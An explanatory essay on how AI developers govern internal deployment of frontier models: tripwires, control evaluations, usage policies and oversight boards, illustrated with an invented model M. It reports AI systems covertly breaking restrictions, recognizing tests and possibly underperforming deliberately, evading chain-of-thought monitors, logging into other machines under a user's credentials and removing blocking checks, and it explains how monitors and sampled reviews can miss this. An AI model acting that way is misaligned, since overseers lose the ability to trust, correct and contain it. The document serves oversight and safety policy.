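In an invented example of these steps, a company of 2,000 people finishes training a model called M on 1 March. It wants M to write research code, and 400 staff are asking for access. In January the company added a tripwire to its safety framework, which is triggered if M covertly breaks an explicit restriction in at least one of 300 simulated research tasks. The promised safeguards are that M has no internet access, a monitor checks all its actions, and two engineers approve every change it makes to code for training, testing or monitoring models. The numbers are all arbitrary, but the company had to choose some.

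**M meets the tripwire** by concealing a violation in 3 of the 300 tasks. The company applies the safeguards and then runs a control evaluation, in which testers try 100 times to get a harmful-looking but harmless change past the monitor and the engineers. Under the framework, the safeguards must catch at least 95 of these attempts. If they catch 97, M can start work under the restrictions, but if they catch only 80, the company refuses internal deployment and the 400 staff keep using the previous model. The company may improve the safeguards and repeat the evaluation, but it may not lower the requirement to 80.

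**The tripwire is not met.** M breaks no restriction in any task, so the company owes no extra safeguards under this tripwire. That doesn't mean the true rate of violations is zero. If M breaks restrictions at a rate p, independently in each task, the chance of seeing no violation in n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate of covert violations that would still produce a clean result on n test tasks at least 5% of the time is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 tasks this is about 1%. If 400 staff each give M ten tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 40 covert violations in 4,000 tasks. With 20 staff it would mean two a day. A clean result therefore better supports starting with a small group than giving everyone access at once.

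The calculation also assumes that M behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. If M behaves better when a task looks like a test, the real figure could be higher than 1%, no matter how many tasks the company adds.

**The result is unclear.** M breaks no restriction, but in 90 of the tasks it writes in its chain of thought that the situation may be a test. The company could discard those 90 and rely on the other 210, which would raise the upper limit to about 1.4%. But M may also have recognized some of the others as tests without writing it down. Unless the framework already specifies the response, people who want to use the model will argue that the clean score is enough. The safest rule is to treat an unclear result as if M had met the tripwire, and to lift the restrictions only when better evidence is available.

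There is precedent for this kind of caution at OpenAI, which reported in December 2025 that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). Unclear test results also occur in practice. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found little change in biological capabilities since the previous Astra model, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. He suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI already treated the model as "High" risk in biology, so it could apply safeguards at that level without settling the disagreement.

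### What OpenAI promises for internal models

OpenAI's texts are the most explicit about internal use. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. When a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI also requires safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The framework covers internal agents only if they are "significant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which agents count.

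OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would use reports on capabilities and safeguards to inform its deployment decisions and would publish the reports with each new model launch. On that schedule, OpenAI would not publish a report for a model it never launched.

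In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach High for AI self-improvement, the category that covers automated AI research. Readers can't tell from this wording whether an internal model reached that level earlier or, if one did, how long OpenAI's researchers were using it.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its practice. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. This table draws on details from *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), published by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

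| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organizations outside OpenAI | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

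*Alignment* here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and a *classifier* is a program that detects dangerous requests or actions and can block them. OpenAI describes the move from research to internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model's actions then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The primer makes much the same distinction between testing and internal deployment. Under this distinction, internal deployment starts when staff take the model out of isolation and use it for work.

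Before that happens, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier work by Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public. As a rule, it requires employees who use Codex to turn on an automatic check that sends risky-looking actions back to them. It monitors all internal use in which a model has tools. In April 2025, by contrast, Stix and colleagues cited evidence that AI companies did not appear to monitor internal use at all.

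By its own account, OpenAI now does much of what the primer recommended, but two gaps remain. First, according to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but this is not a promise that it will. Second, the system card and the outside tests of the most capable models come at the external stage, so staff can use a model that has access to the company's source code before anyone outside has tested it or read about it.

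OpenAI uses weaker wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. The framework states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but doesn't tie the assessment to the day staff get access. When OpenAI announced the framework, it explained that practices going beyond current legal requirements stay in the Preparedness Framework. A reader who looks only at the regulatory document will therefore underestimate what OpenAI says it does. OpenAI is also freer to drop practices that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

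### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and weaker policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of April 2025 included provisions on employees' use of models and on autonomous AI research. In it, Anthropic also promised better protection against insiders as part of preparing for a higher safety level, ASL-4. Anthropic replaced that text in February 2026 with version 3, which relies on Risk Reports, so the earlier wording is no longer a guide to what the company promises.

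The current threshold for AI research, whether AI is doubling the pace of progress, is awkward to test before a model is used internally. A company can run a hacking test on a model that nobody has used yet, but it can't measure how much a model has sped up research until researchers have worked with it for some time. Anthropic can also cross the threshold by expecting faster progress, which helps, but someone has to make and defend that forecast. Anthropic and Cotra disagree over whether the company has already crossed the threshold, which shows how hard this is. Anthropic decides whether it has, and the public sees only redacted evidence.

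Anthropic accepts the primer's premise. According to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios investigation, the company believes that holding back a release does not make a model safe, because risks remain while staff use it.

The primer describes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as an early attempt to deal with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. This was relevant to internal models, since a deceptive model is dangerous wherever it runs, but the framework named the risk without committing to test for it by a certain date. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This extension is narrower than what the primer recommends. M's first 20 users might not count as large-scale, and a model that was dangerous for reasons other than its research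 ability would not be covered.

Weaker policies can be hard to recognize because nearly all of them promise tests "before deployment". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of tests as a shared feature of such policies, giving "before deployment, during training, and after deployment" as examples. If a company uses "deployment" to mean release, it can keep a promise to test before deployment while using a model internally for months without a test. A policy covers internal models only if it defines deployment to include staff access, as the primer does, or names internal use separately. Such a clause is the first thing to look for in the policy of any developer that says less about internal use than OpenAI.

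### Models that recognize tests

The most serious weakness in the primer's first step is that a model may notice the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, calls this *eval awareness*. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from a simulated tool or an obstacle that seems deliberately placed. A new model may easily recognize an environment as artificial even if it looked real to the previous generation, so M's developers cannot simply reuse the tests they wrote for its predecessor.

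The effect doesn't always make a model look better in tests. OpenAI found that models which reason a great deal about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. This is encouraging, but these results concern ordinary disregard of warnings. They are weak evidence about a model that schemes, which would have a reason to look good specifically in tests. Real use is also hard to score, because OpenAI's monitors may miss some misbehavior.

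The problem seems to be growing. In the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports more signs of eval awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two findings are worse together, because reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to tell that a model has recognized a test.

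Companies can make their tests more realistic. OpenAI does this by removing personal details from real conversations and having a new model continue them. If the original task involved tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. But the simulation has flaws too, and a capable model may notice them. OpenAI also gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehavior, and they change the task after each attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked them.

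Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This is evidence against treating the primer's procedure as a one-time check, and for giving a model that passes the tests a small, closely monitored trial that the company can stop at any time. Such a trial reveals some failures by letting them happen, so a company can only run one where it could survive the likely failures.

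### Updates, rewritten thresholds and late checks

The primer describes a company testing a model and then deploying it. Suppose instead that M's developers train it further every week on the results of its work. The model that staff use in May then differs slightly from the one the company tested in March, though no one deployed a new model on any particular day. Someone reading the framework literally could argue that the March test still covers the May model.

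The company can avoid this by testing M when it changes rather than when it is deployed. It could repeat the 300 tasks every month, and also whenever M has had more than a set amount of further training or gains a new permission. OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause the training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. Under that rule, a company could not avoid a check by never declaring a deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI admits that the safety case process slows its releases.

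Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. METR counts periodic updates among the common elements of these policies, and they are useful because a threshold written in 2024 may measure the wrong thing in 2026. But they also let a company move a threshold that its newest model is about to meet. In August 2026, as its models were reaching the Critical level for cyber capabilities, OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is not evidence of bad faith, since the company was also tightening its controls and had paused its largest planned training run. However, an outsider would have to compare the two versions line by line to know whether a threshold had moved.

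A simple protection is to hold a model to the thresholds in force when its training began. If a company started training a model in January and revised its framework in February, the January thresholds would still apply to that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the more ambitious proposal that the largest companies agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. No agreement yet binds the whole industry, according to Inc. Russia.

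A test before staff access may still come too late. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, the safety measure the primer relies on. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly involved, which was still in what it calls the research stage, so a rule that took effect only at internal deployment would not have stopped the break-in. OpenAI has since concluded that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

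*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), published two months before the primer, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, partly to reduce the burden. For M, the company would choose the tripwire, secure the weights, and check the test environment for ways M could escape before that run begins. It should also test unfinished versions of M during training. If an early version conceals violations in January, the developers can still change the training. That would be harder on 1 March, when they will have paid for a finished model and 400 colleagues will be waiting for it.

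## Writing and disclosing an internal usage policy

Under the primer's proposal, the independent board prepares an internal usage policy for each model after the tests. Stix and colleagues want staff to accept the policy, much as customers accept terms of service.

At a minimum, the primer recommends dividing access by need. Selected staff and AI systems, such as those doing security research, get full access, possibly after a security clearance. Others, such as product and sales teams, get limited access or none. Stix and colleagues also suggest training before access, regular security assessments and practice in responding to incidents. They say little about tasks and permissions, so a company has to work out most of the policy's content itself.

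### What the policy has to settle

An internal usage policy should first define who counts as a user. Contractors may have access as well as employees, and companies can overlook them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its first Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors at outside firms work on these platforms. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

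The policy also has to specify which tasks the AI system may do. Stix and colleagues distinguish between light help with someone's own work, support tasks whose output a person or another system acts on, and work as a virtual colleague that makes decisions on its own. Permission for light help should not extend to the other two.

What a model is permitted to do matters at least as much as who can use it. An engineer has far more power with a model that can act than with one that can only exchange text. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system might be able to read proprietary code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and connect to other internal AI systems. A policy should treat each of these as a separate permission.

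The policy should also specify when access ends. In the United States, according to the primer's appendix, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to test-fly a new aircraft, and may then fly it only for the stated purpose and within a designated area. Access to a model could similarly be limited to a stated purpose and computing environment, and expire on a set date.

Finally, the policy has to identify which models it covers. Staff may train a model further and create variants that are hard to track, so the rules should apply to every version and continue after release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* deliberately departs from Apollo's definition of internal deployment by including any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This is the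 better definition for a usage policy, because releasing a chatbot version to customers doesn't make a model with write access to the company's training code any safer.

### AI systems as users

Stix and colleagues take up Google DeepMind's suggestion that a company treat an AI system as "a principal", meaning a user with its own identity and permissions. Companies need this when they use the orchestration layers that Kwon and Casper describe, in which one AI system decides which others to call. Suppose a salesperson has no access to a restricted model but can use the company's ordinary assistant, which passes difficult questions to that model. The salesperson then has indirect access to the restricted model, and the log shows only the assistant.

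Two rules would prevent this. Each agent gets its own account, and an agent working for someone never has more access than that person.

An agent that runs on its user's account inherits access to everything the user can reach. When OpenAI replayed earlier work by its long-running model with new safeguards in place, the model found that a resource was missing and logged in to other machines under its user's name without a good reason. It also tried and failed to access machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI judged the incident low severity. A separate identity could have limited the model's access to the one machine it needed.

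### How access narrows as capability rises

Stix and colleagues want access to narrow as internal models become more capable. A company can widen access to a single model after a small trial, as OpenAI recommends, but each more capable successor should start with fewer users or fewer permissions than the model before it.

Developers have a commercial incentive to widen internal access as models become more capable, since a more capable model is useful to more people. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models with advanced hacking abilities, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and Anthropic had it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic nevertheless described it as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

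Limiting a model to a few leaders also reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but leaves hardly anyone to notice if they do. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that access limited to leadership would come with almost no meaningful oversight, and their power scenario begins with such access. They don't reconcile this with their advice to narrow access. The best solution is probably to reduce the number of people who can give the model tasks while keeping its logs open to reviewers who don't report to those people.

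### A one-page policy for model M

This invented policy assumes that M concealed violations in its tests but that the safeguards passed their evaluation, so the company may use M under restrictions. It divides the 400 requests as follows.

**Usage policy for M, in force from 10 March to 8 June**

| Tier | People | Permitted tasks | What M may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent | 20 safety and training researchers | Writing and running research code | Read research code, run experiments in an isolated environment, propose code changes | Background check, half a day of training, renewal every 30 days |
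| 2. Text only | 130 engineers and researchers | Explaining, drafting and debugging code | Answer questions about text the user pastes in | One hour of training, access until 8 June |
| 3. No access | 250 other applicants | None | Nothing | May apply again at the next review |

1. These rules cover every version of M, and still apply to internal use after a release.
2. Nobody, whatever their rank, may connect M to the internet, switch off its monitor or logs, or let it change its own weights.
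3. Two engineers approve any code M writes for training, testing or monitoring models, whoever submits it.
4. Each person and each AI agent has a separate account. Only the company's experiment scheduler may call M automatically, and only for Tier 1 users.
5. The board approves exceptions in writing for at most seven days. No exception may suspend rules 2 or 3. All Tier 1 users can read the list of exceptions.
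6. Reviewers outside the user's reporting line check the logs daily and the list of accounts monthly.
7. The company reviews this policy whenever M receives further training or a new permission.

The size of Tier 1 depends on how much code the reviewers can read. Suppose each user has M propose three changes a day to critical code, and each of the two engineers needs 15 minutes per change. For N users the company then needs

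N × 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5N hours of review a day

If all 400 applicants had agent access, review would take 600 hours, a full working day for 75 engineers. With 20 users, it takes 30 hours, or a day for about four engineers. If a company admits more users than its reviewers can handle, it should expect reviewers to approve code without reading it.

Three of the 400 requests show how the policy works.

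A safety researcher wants M to write and run experiments on detecting sabotage. M needs to use tools for this work and can do all of it in the isolated environment. The researcher passes the check, completes the training and gets Tier 1 access for 30 days.

An engineer wants M to edit the company's data-processing software directly. His access is limited to Tier 2, because M can suggest the code and he can enter it himself. If the software prepares training data, rule 3 still applies, even though he submits the code under his own name.

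The company refuses the chief executive's request to use M without logs to plan a confidential acquisition. Rule 2 has no exceptions, and the previous model can do the work. Confidentiality doesn't justify turning off logging, because the company can limit who reads those logs.

### Who should see the policy

Stix and colleagues have three audiences in mind, and would tell the public least.

| Audience | What the primer proposes | What the invented company shares |
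|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | The usage policy and a system card, ahead of internal use | The full policy and M's test results, including the concealed violations |
| A government agency | The policy and the other safety documents, where national security is at stake | The same, with a list of account holders by role and all exceptions |
| The public | At most a high-level outline of how the company governs internal use | A summary of its standing rules, with the number of users in each tier and the number of exceptions |

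Staff need this information because someone who uses a model for one task may not know what it can do on other tasks. An engineer who knows that M has concealed violations will read its code more carefully. The agency can compare the policy with actual access.

The usage policy is not among the primer's examples of what the public might learn. Stix and colleagues would tell the public little because they fear a race, in which a company that learns it is far behind a rival may cut corners to catch up.

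That is a good reason to keep test scores secret, but a much weaker reason to keep usage rules secret. A rival that learns M can do a researcher's work has a reason to hurry, but it gains little from learning that 20 people may use a company's strongest model as an agent and that none of them may switch off the logs. The invented company can also publish its standing rules for any internal model without revealing that M exists.

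Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A list of people with access would help a spy choose whom to approach, and a description of the monitor could help someone evade it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reserves indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential reports to regulators.

### The case for wider publication

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* contains the most detailed proposal for increasing public disclosure. Developers would disclose roughly how many employees have access to the models and how senior they are, which uses the company prohibits, what rules staff must follow, how long models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

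One argument for publishing the policy is that outsiders find faults that companies miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Another is that publication lets people compare a company's later conduct with what it said. It might also lead companies to compete to look more responsible.

Rein's work is weak evidence for publishing to everyone, because he needed access to the systems rather than a public summary. It supports sharing details with qualified outsiders, which the proposal also recommends. The two positions are close in practice, since both would give the public a summary and keep sensitive details for selected recipients. The main difference is that the newer proposal would include the usage rules themselves in the summary.

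The paper also partly agrees with the primer, conceding that news of a company moving much of its computing power to internal use could push competitors to do the same. It raises two further problems. Companies may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find, and a company with mediocre rules may defend them by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Confidential reviews would help with the first problem but not the second.

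The paper would have companies prioritize four disclosures: the behaviors they monitor and how they would respond, the ways their internal models are more capable than their public ones, their safeguards, and the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. Who has access is not on this list. That makes sense for the risk of sabotage by a model, but for the risk that a few insiders misuse one, companies should first disclose the number and seniority of users and any exceptions.

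Publishing general rules and rounded numbers seems worth the small competitive disadvantage. Names, details of the monitor and the exact place of a model in the training process should stay confidential.

### What developers have disclosed

A published policy states what a company will do with future models, so outsiders can check whether it does. A remark in a system card or blog post usually describes what the company did with one model, without committing it to do the same with later models. Most public information about access to unreleased models consists of such remarks.

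In July 2026 OpenAI described the trial of its long-running model as "limited, monitored internal use", but didn't say how many people had access or which teams they were on. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic discussed two internal models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of them was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. An outsider couldn't tell from either remark whether a particular employee should have had access.

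Some companies gave more specific answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Two said staff could use helpful-only models only for a limited time, after applying with a legitimate research need. One of the two also said it kept logs of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Another company reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. When asked about safeguards like these, OpenAI referred to its answer about the Preparedness Framework. That answer concerned models at the Critical level and did not address staff access. All these answers are self-reported, and a company can abandon a survey answer more easily than a published policy.

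Companies have disclosed less about what internal models are allowed to do than about how they monitor those models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logging among the controls on access to unreleased models' weights. These controls protect against copying a model rather than misusing one. The framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model evades oversight. According to eWeek, OpenAI announced tighter permissions and network access across its research systems in August 2026.

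IST, an American security think tank, reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model has a section on deployment and usage patterns. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, gave the full text to its technical employees, and promised it to some outside reviewers. It also asked all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is an example of the layered disclosure the primer recommends, and it usefully adds a way for readers of the full text to object to the redactions.

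Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August 2026, reports that monitoring after the fact now extends beyond high-risk evaluations and training to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. This leaves some use unmonitored, and a control against accidents may not stop someone who does it on purpose. In September, Anthropic went further and stated that a monitor checks every action of its internal agents.

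OpenAI's new monitor for long-running models follows a whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether the alarm was false and the model should continue. This arrangement works if the user is careful and the model is at fault, but it offers little protection against a user who wants the model to break the rules. A usage policy should therefore require that serious alerts also go to a second person.

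OpenAI's November account of its three stages comes closest to a usage policy, because it includes general rules for staff, such as the automatic check on risky actions in Codex. But it is still far from a document that someone could use to decide the 400 requests for M.

### How usage policies fail

A policy can be too vague to check. "Staff with a legitimate need may use M responsibly" could be read to permit or forbid almost any of the 400 requests. In the Future of Life Institute survey, one company said its approach to internal safeguards was "nuanced" and depended on the product surface, the classifier, the type of harm and the use case. That may be true, but nobody could tell whether the company had broken such a rule.

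More specific wording makes it easier for critics to challenge a company's conduct. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, accuses the company of breaking its own policy, which requires it to discuss risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. Critics could make this accusation only because Anthropic had published a specific duty. The post argues that launch partners had access well before the company published its update on 7 April. Whether the accusation is right depends partly on whether access for a few partners counts as a release.

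Exceptions for senior staff are more dangerous than they look, because the primer's power scenario involves executives. Executives also have ordinary reasons to request exceptions, such as confidential work or a demonstration for investors, and few employees will refuse them. A company should decide in advance which rules have no exceptions, and have someone the executive can't dismiss decide on requests for exceptions to the others. Administrators who can create accounts or edit logs need the same restrictions, since they can give themselves access without asking.

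Shared accounts make the rest of the policy hard to enforce. If five people use one login, no one can tell from the log which of them did what. A stolen key causes the same problem. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They then used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip. Keys tied to one person and one task, with a short expiry date, would have limited the damage.

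A company can also publish an excellent policy and ignore it. The remedy is a record of compliance that shows how many accounts each tier had on a given date, how many exceptions the company granted, how many violations it found, and what it did about them. A record with no failures deserves suspicion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report does include failures, such as a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

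*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later count against them. This seems too optimistic, because a false record is risky only if someone is likely to discover the truth, which requires whistleblowers or outside reviewers with access to the logs. The paper mentions one step in this direction, a 2026 METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models.

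### Questions for judging a policy

1. Does the policy cover contractors, AI agents and every version of the model?
2. Would two people who read it separately reach the same decision on the same request?
3. Does it state which tasks and permissions each group has, and when they expire?
4. Which rules bind the chief executive, and who can grant exceptions to the others?
5. Can the company trace every action to one person or one agent?
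6. Who reads the logs, and do they report to the people whose use they check?
7. Has anyone outside the company compared the policy with the actual list of accounts?

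## Who approves internal deployment and who checks the decision

Someone has to write M's usage policy and open and close the accounts. Stix and colleagues divide this work between two bodies. The Internal Deployment Team tests each new model, applies the safeguards and reports to the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which decides whether staff may use the model. The company records both bodies' duties in its oversight framework, which Stix and colleagues outline but leave for later research to detail.

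The team consists of employees, some with technical expertise and some with governance expertise. The company can hire them for this work or assign existing staff. The board should be independent, so that people with less at stake question the team's results and assumptions. The board can consult outside experts when it is unsure, but it makes the final decision.

The board oversees the team's work, but Stix and colleagues don't specify which executive manages the team. This gap is serious because the board learns about a model mostly through the team. If the head of research wants M in use by April and also decides the testers' promotions, the board may get an overly favorable report. The team's manager should be an executive whose targets don't depend on M.

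### The six steps, applied to M

The primer's appendix describes how the two bodies could work together in six steps. In the invented example, the company takes M through them as follows.

| Step | What happens with M | What passes between team and board |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test and restrict | From 1 to 5 March the team runs the 300 tasks, finds three concealed violations, applies the promised safeguards and tests those too | Nothing yet |
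| 2. Report | On 6 March the team summarizes its findings | A report on the tests and safeguards, and a system card for M |
| 3. Decide | By 9 March the board approves M for 150 people and writes the usage policy | The board's questions and the team's answers |
| 4. Open access | On 10 March the team creates the accounts and starts enforcing the limits | The board's decision and the usage policy |
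| 5. Inform others | The board sends documents to the account holders and a government agency | Nothing new |
| 6. Keep watching | Until 8 June the team repeats its tests and the board checks how staff use M | Test results and usage records go to the board, and any changes to the policy go to the team |

Nobody gets access to M until the board has decided, even if the board is slow. This is the right default when 400 people are waiting.

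Of the two documents in step 2, the report is for the board, while the system card later goes to staff and perhaps to an agency. The team can therefore explain exactly how the monitor works in the report and leave those details out of the card.

Step 3 is only useful if the board asks questions. The safeguards caught 97 of the 100 test attempts, more than the required 95, but the board still asks how the other three got through. It learns that the engineers approved all three at the end of long review sessions, so it limits agent access to 20 people to keep the review load manageable.

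Steps 4 and 5 should be swapped. As listed, the board informs staff after the team has opened access, but elsewhere in the primer Stix and colleagues want staff to have the system card before internal deployment. The invented company sends the card and the policy to the 150 account holders on 9 March, a day before their accounts open.

### What the board may demand

The company has to decide in the oversight framework what information the board can get, what tools it can use and whom it may inform.

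Stix and colleagues would let the board review usage daily and audit permissions regularly, especially after a near miss. The board could also ask the team for regular updates on what a model can do and new ways staff have found to use it. These updates matter most when a model is in use for a long time and its developers keep changing it. The board could also require further tests by outsiders, set up channels for staff to raise concerns, and make training and incident exercises a condition of access.

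Most of the proposed tools are already used in computer security and finance. Dashboards compare usage with the limits in the policy, and software flags unusual patterns, as it does on a bank's trading desk. Other programs lock an account after a violation or detect attempts to connect without permission. The company keeps records of all this for someone else to check later. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues suggest independent experts, or resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

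Suppose that on 2 April the dashboard shows 900 requests to M overnight from one text-only account. The system locks the account, and the board finds that an engineer's script was using his login, although only the experiment scheduler may call M automatically. The board then has all 150 accounts audited and finds two more scripts. Nobody meant any harm, but all three scripts had been using M without the board's approval.

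The board's right to inform others is particularly valuable because it can still work when the board's other powers fail. If managers ignore the board's decision, the board can tell the agency, as long as it doesn't need the managers' consent.

Stix and colleagues do not list a power to withdraw approval. They probably take it for granted, but a company should write it down, because stopping a model that 150 people already rely on is harder than refusing to approve it.

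### Outside experts or government officials

Stix and colleagues describe two main forms for the board. In one, the company appoints independent experts, either as a new board or as a separate group within an existing external one. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could fill this role, at least provisionally. The Forum would be a poor substitute for independent experts, because each company's rivals would be judging its most secret model. They might be too strict for competitive reasons, or too lenient because their own models would be reviewed next.

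In the other form, officials from selected government agencies staff the board. Stix and colleagues have this form in mind for models so capable that they concern national security, because a government may want to oversee them whatever safeguards the company has applied. The officials could require security clearances and background checks before anyone uses the model.

One clear advantage of officials is that the company can't dismiss them. Another is that they may know about threats the company hasn't heard of, such as a foreign attempt to steal the model. But few agencies have people who can judge a control evaluation, and such people may be hard to keep. Officials might also want the model for their own agency. The primer's power scenario includes governments that come to depend on a company's AI, and a board of officials that decides who may use that AI would not be a neutral check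 on that danger.

For most companies, a board of outside experts is the better starting point. A government official could attend as a non-voting observer, see every document and report back. This would require a willing agency, but it would give the government early warning without making it responsible for approving each model.

### Weaknesses in the design

The board writes the usage policy and later checks whether staff follow it. If the model causes trouble while everyone is following the policy, the board has to find fault with its own rules. The team has the same conflict because it applies the safeguards and then reports on how well they work. It would be better for the team to draft the policy and the board to amend and approve it. Someone from outside both bodies should then compare the policy with actual use once or twice a year. The outside reviewers mentioned in the primer's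 footnote would be well suited to this.

The company also appoints the board. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, but an outsider who wants another term, or whose university wants a grant from the company, has conflicts too. Non-renewable terms would help, as would pay that does not depend on the company's value. In the invented company, members serve a single three-year term, and the chief executive cannot choose or remove them alone.

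Daily usage reviews are more than a part-time board can manage. Suppose M's 20 agent users each give it ten tasks a day, and reading the record of each task takes five minutes. Reading all 200 records would take nearly 17 hours. Five outside experts who each work two days a month have 80 hours between them, which would run out in less than a week.

Reading a random sample is much more realistic. If M conceals a violation in two of the 200 tasks every day, the chance that ten randomly chosen records include at least one of them is

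1 − (190/200 × 189/199) ≈ 10%

Over 21 working days, the chance rises to 1 − 0.902²¹, or about 88%, for 50 minutes of reading a day. This assumes the reader recognizes any violation they see. M was hiding these violations, so the true figure is lower, but the board would still have some chance of finding a problem that the team's monitor missed. The board needs at least one employee of its own to do the reading. That person should also draw the sample, because otherwise the team could leave out embarrassing records.

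In a footnote, Stix and colleagues acknowledge the worst weakness of an external board, which is that others may have the authority to overrule or disband it. They cite the aftermath of decisions by an earlier OpenAI board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Those directors had full legal authority over the company, which the board the primer proposes would lack.

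No charter can completely solve this, because directors can usually undo what they have set up, but a company can make an override slow and visible. At M, only a vote of all the directors can overrule the board, and the account holders and the agency must receive the written reasons within a day. Disbanding the board takes 90 days' notice, during which nobody can approve a new model for internal use. An outsider judging a real company will learn more by asking what happens after the board says no than by reading a list of its distinguished members.

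### Committees that developers already have

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does part of the work of both bodies proposed in the primer. But it only advises management, and it doesn't have to examine a model before internal deployment.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the board the primer recommends is its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. It remained a committee of the nonprofit foundation after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The committee can delay or stop a release over safety concerns, but OpenAI has been much less clear about whether staff need its approval before they start using a model internally.

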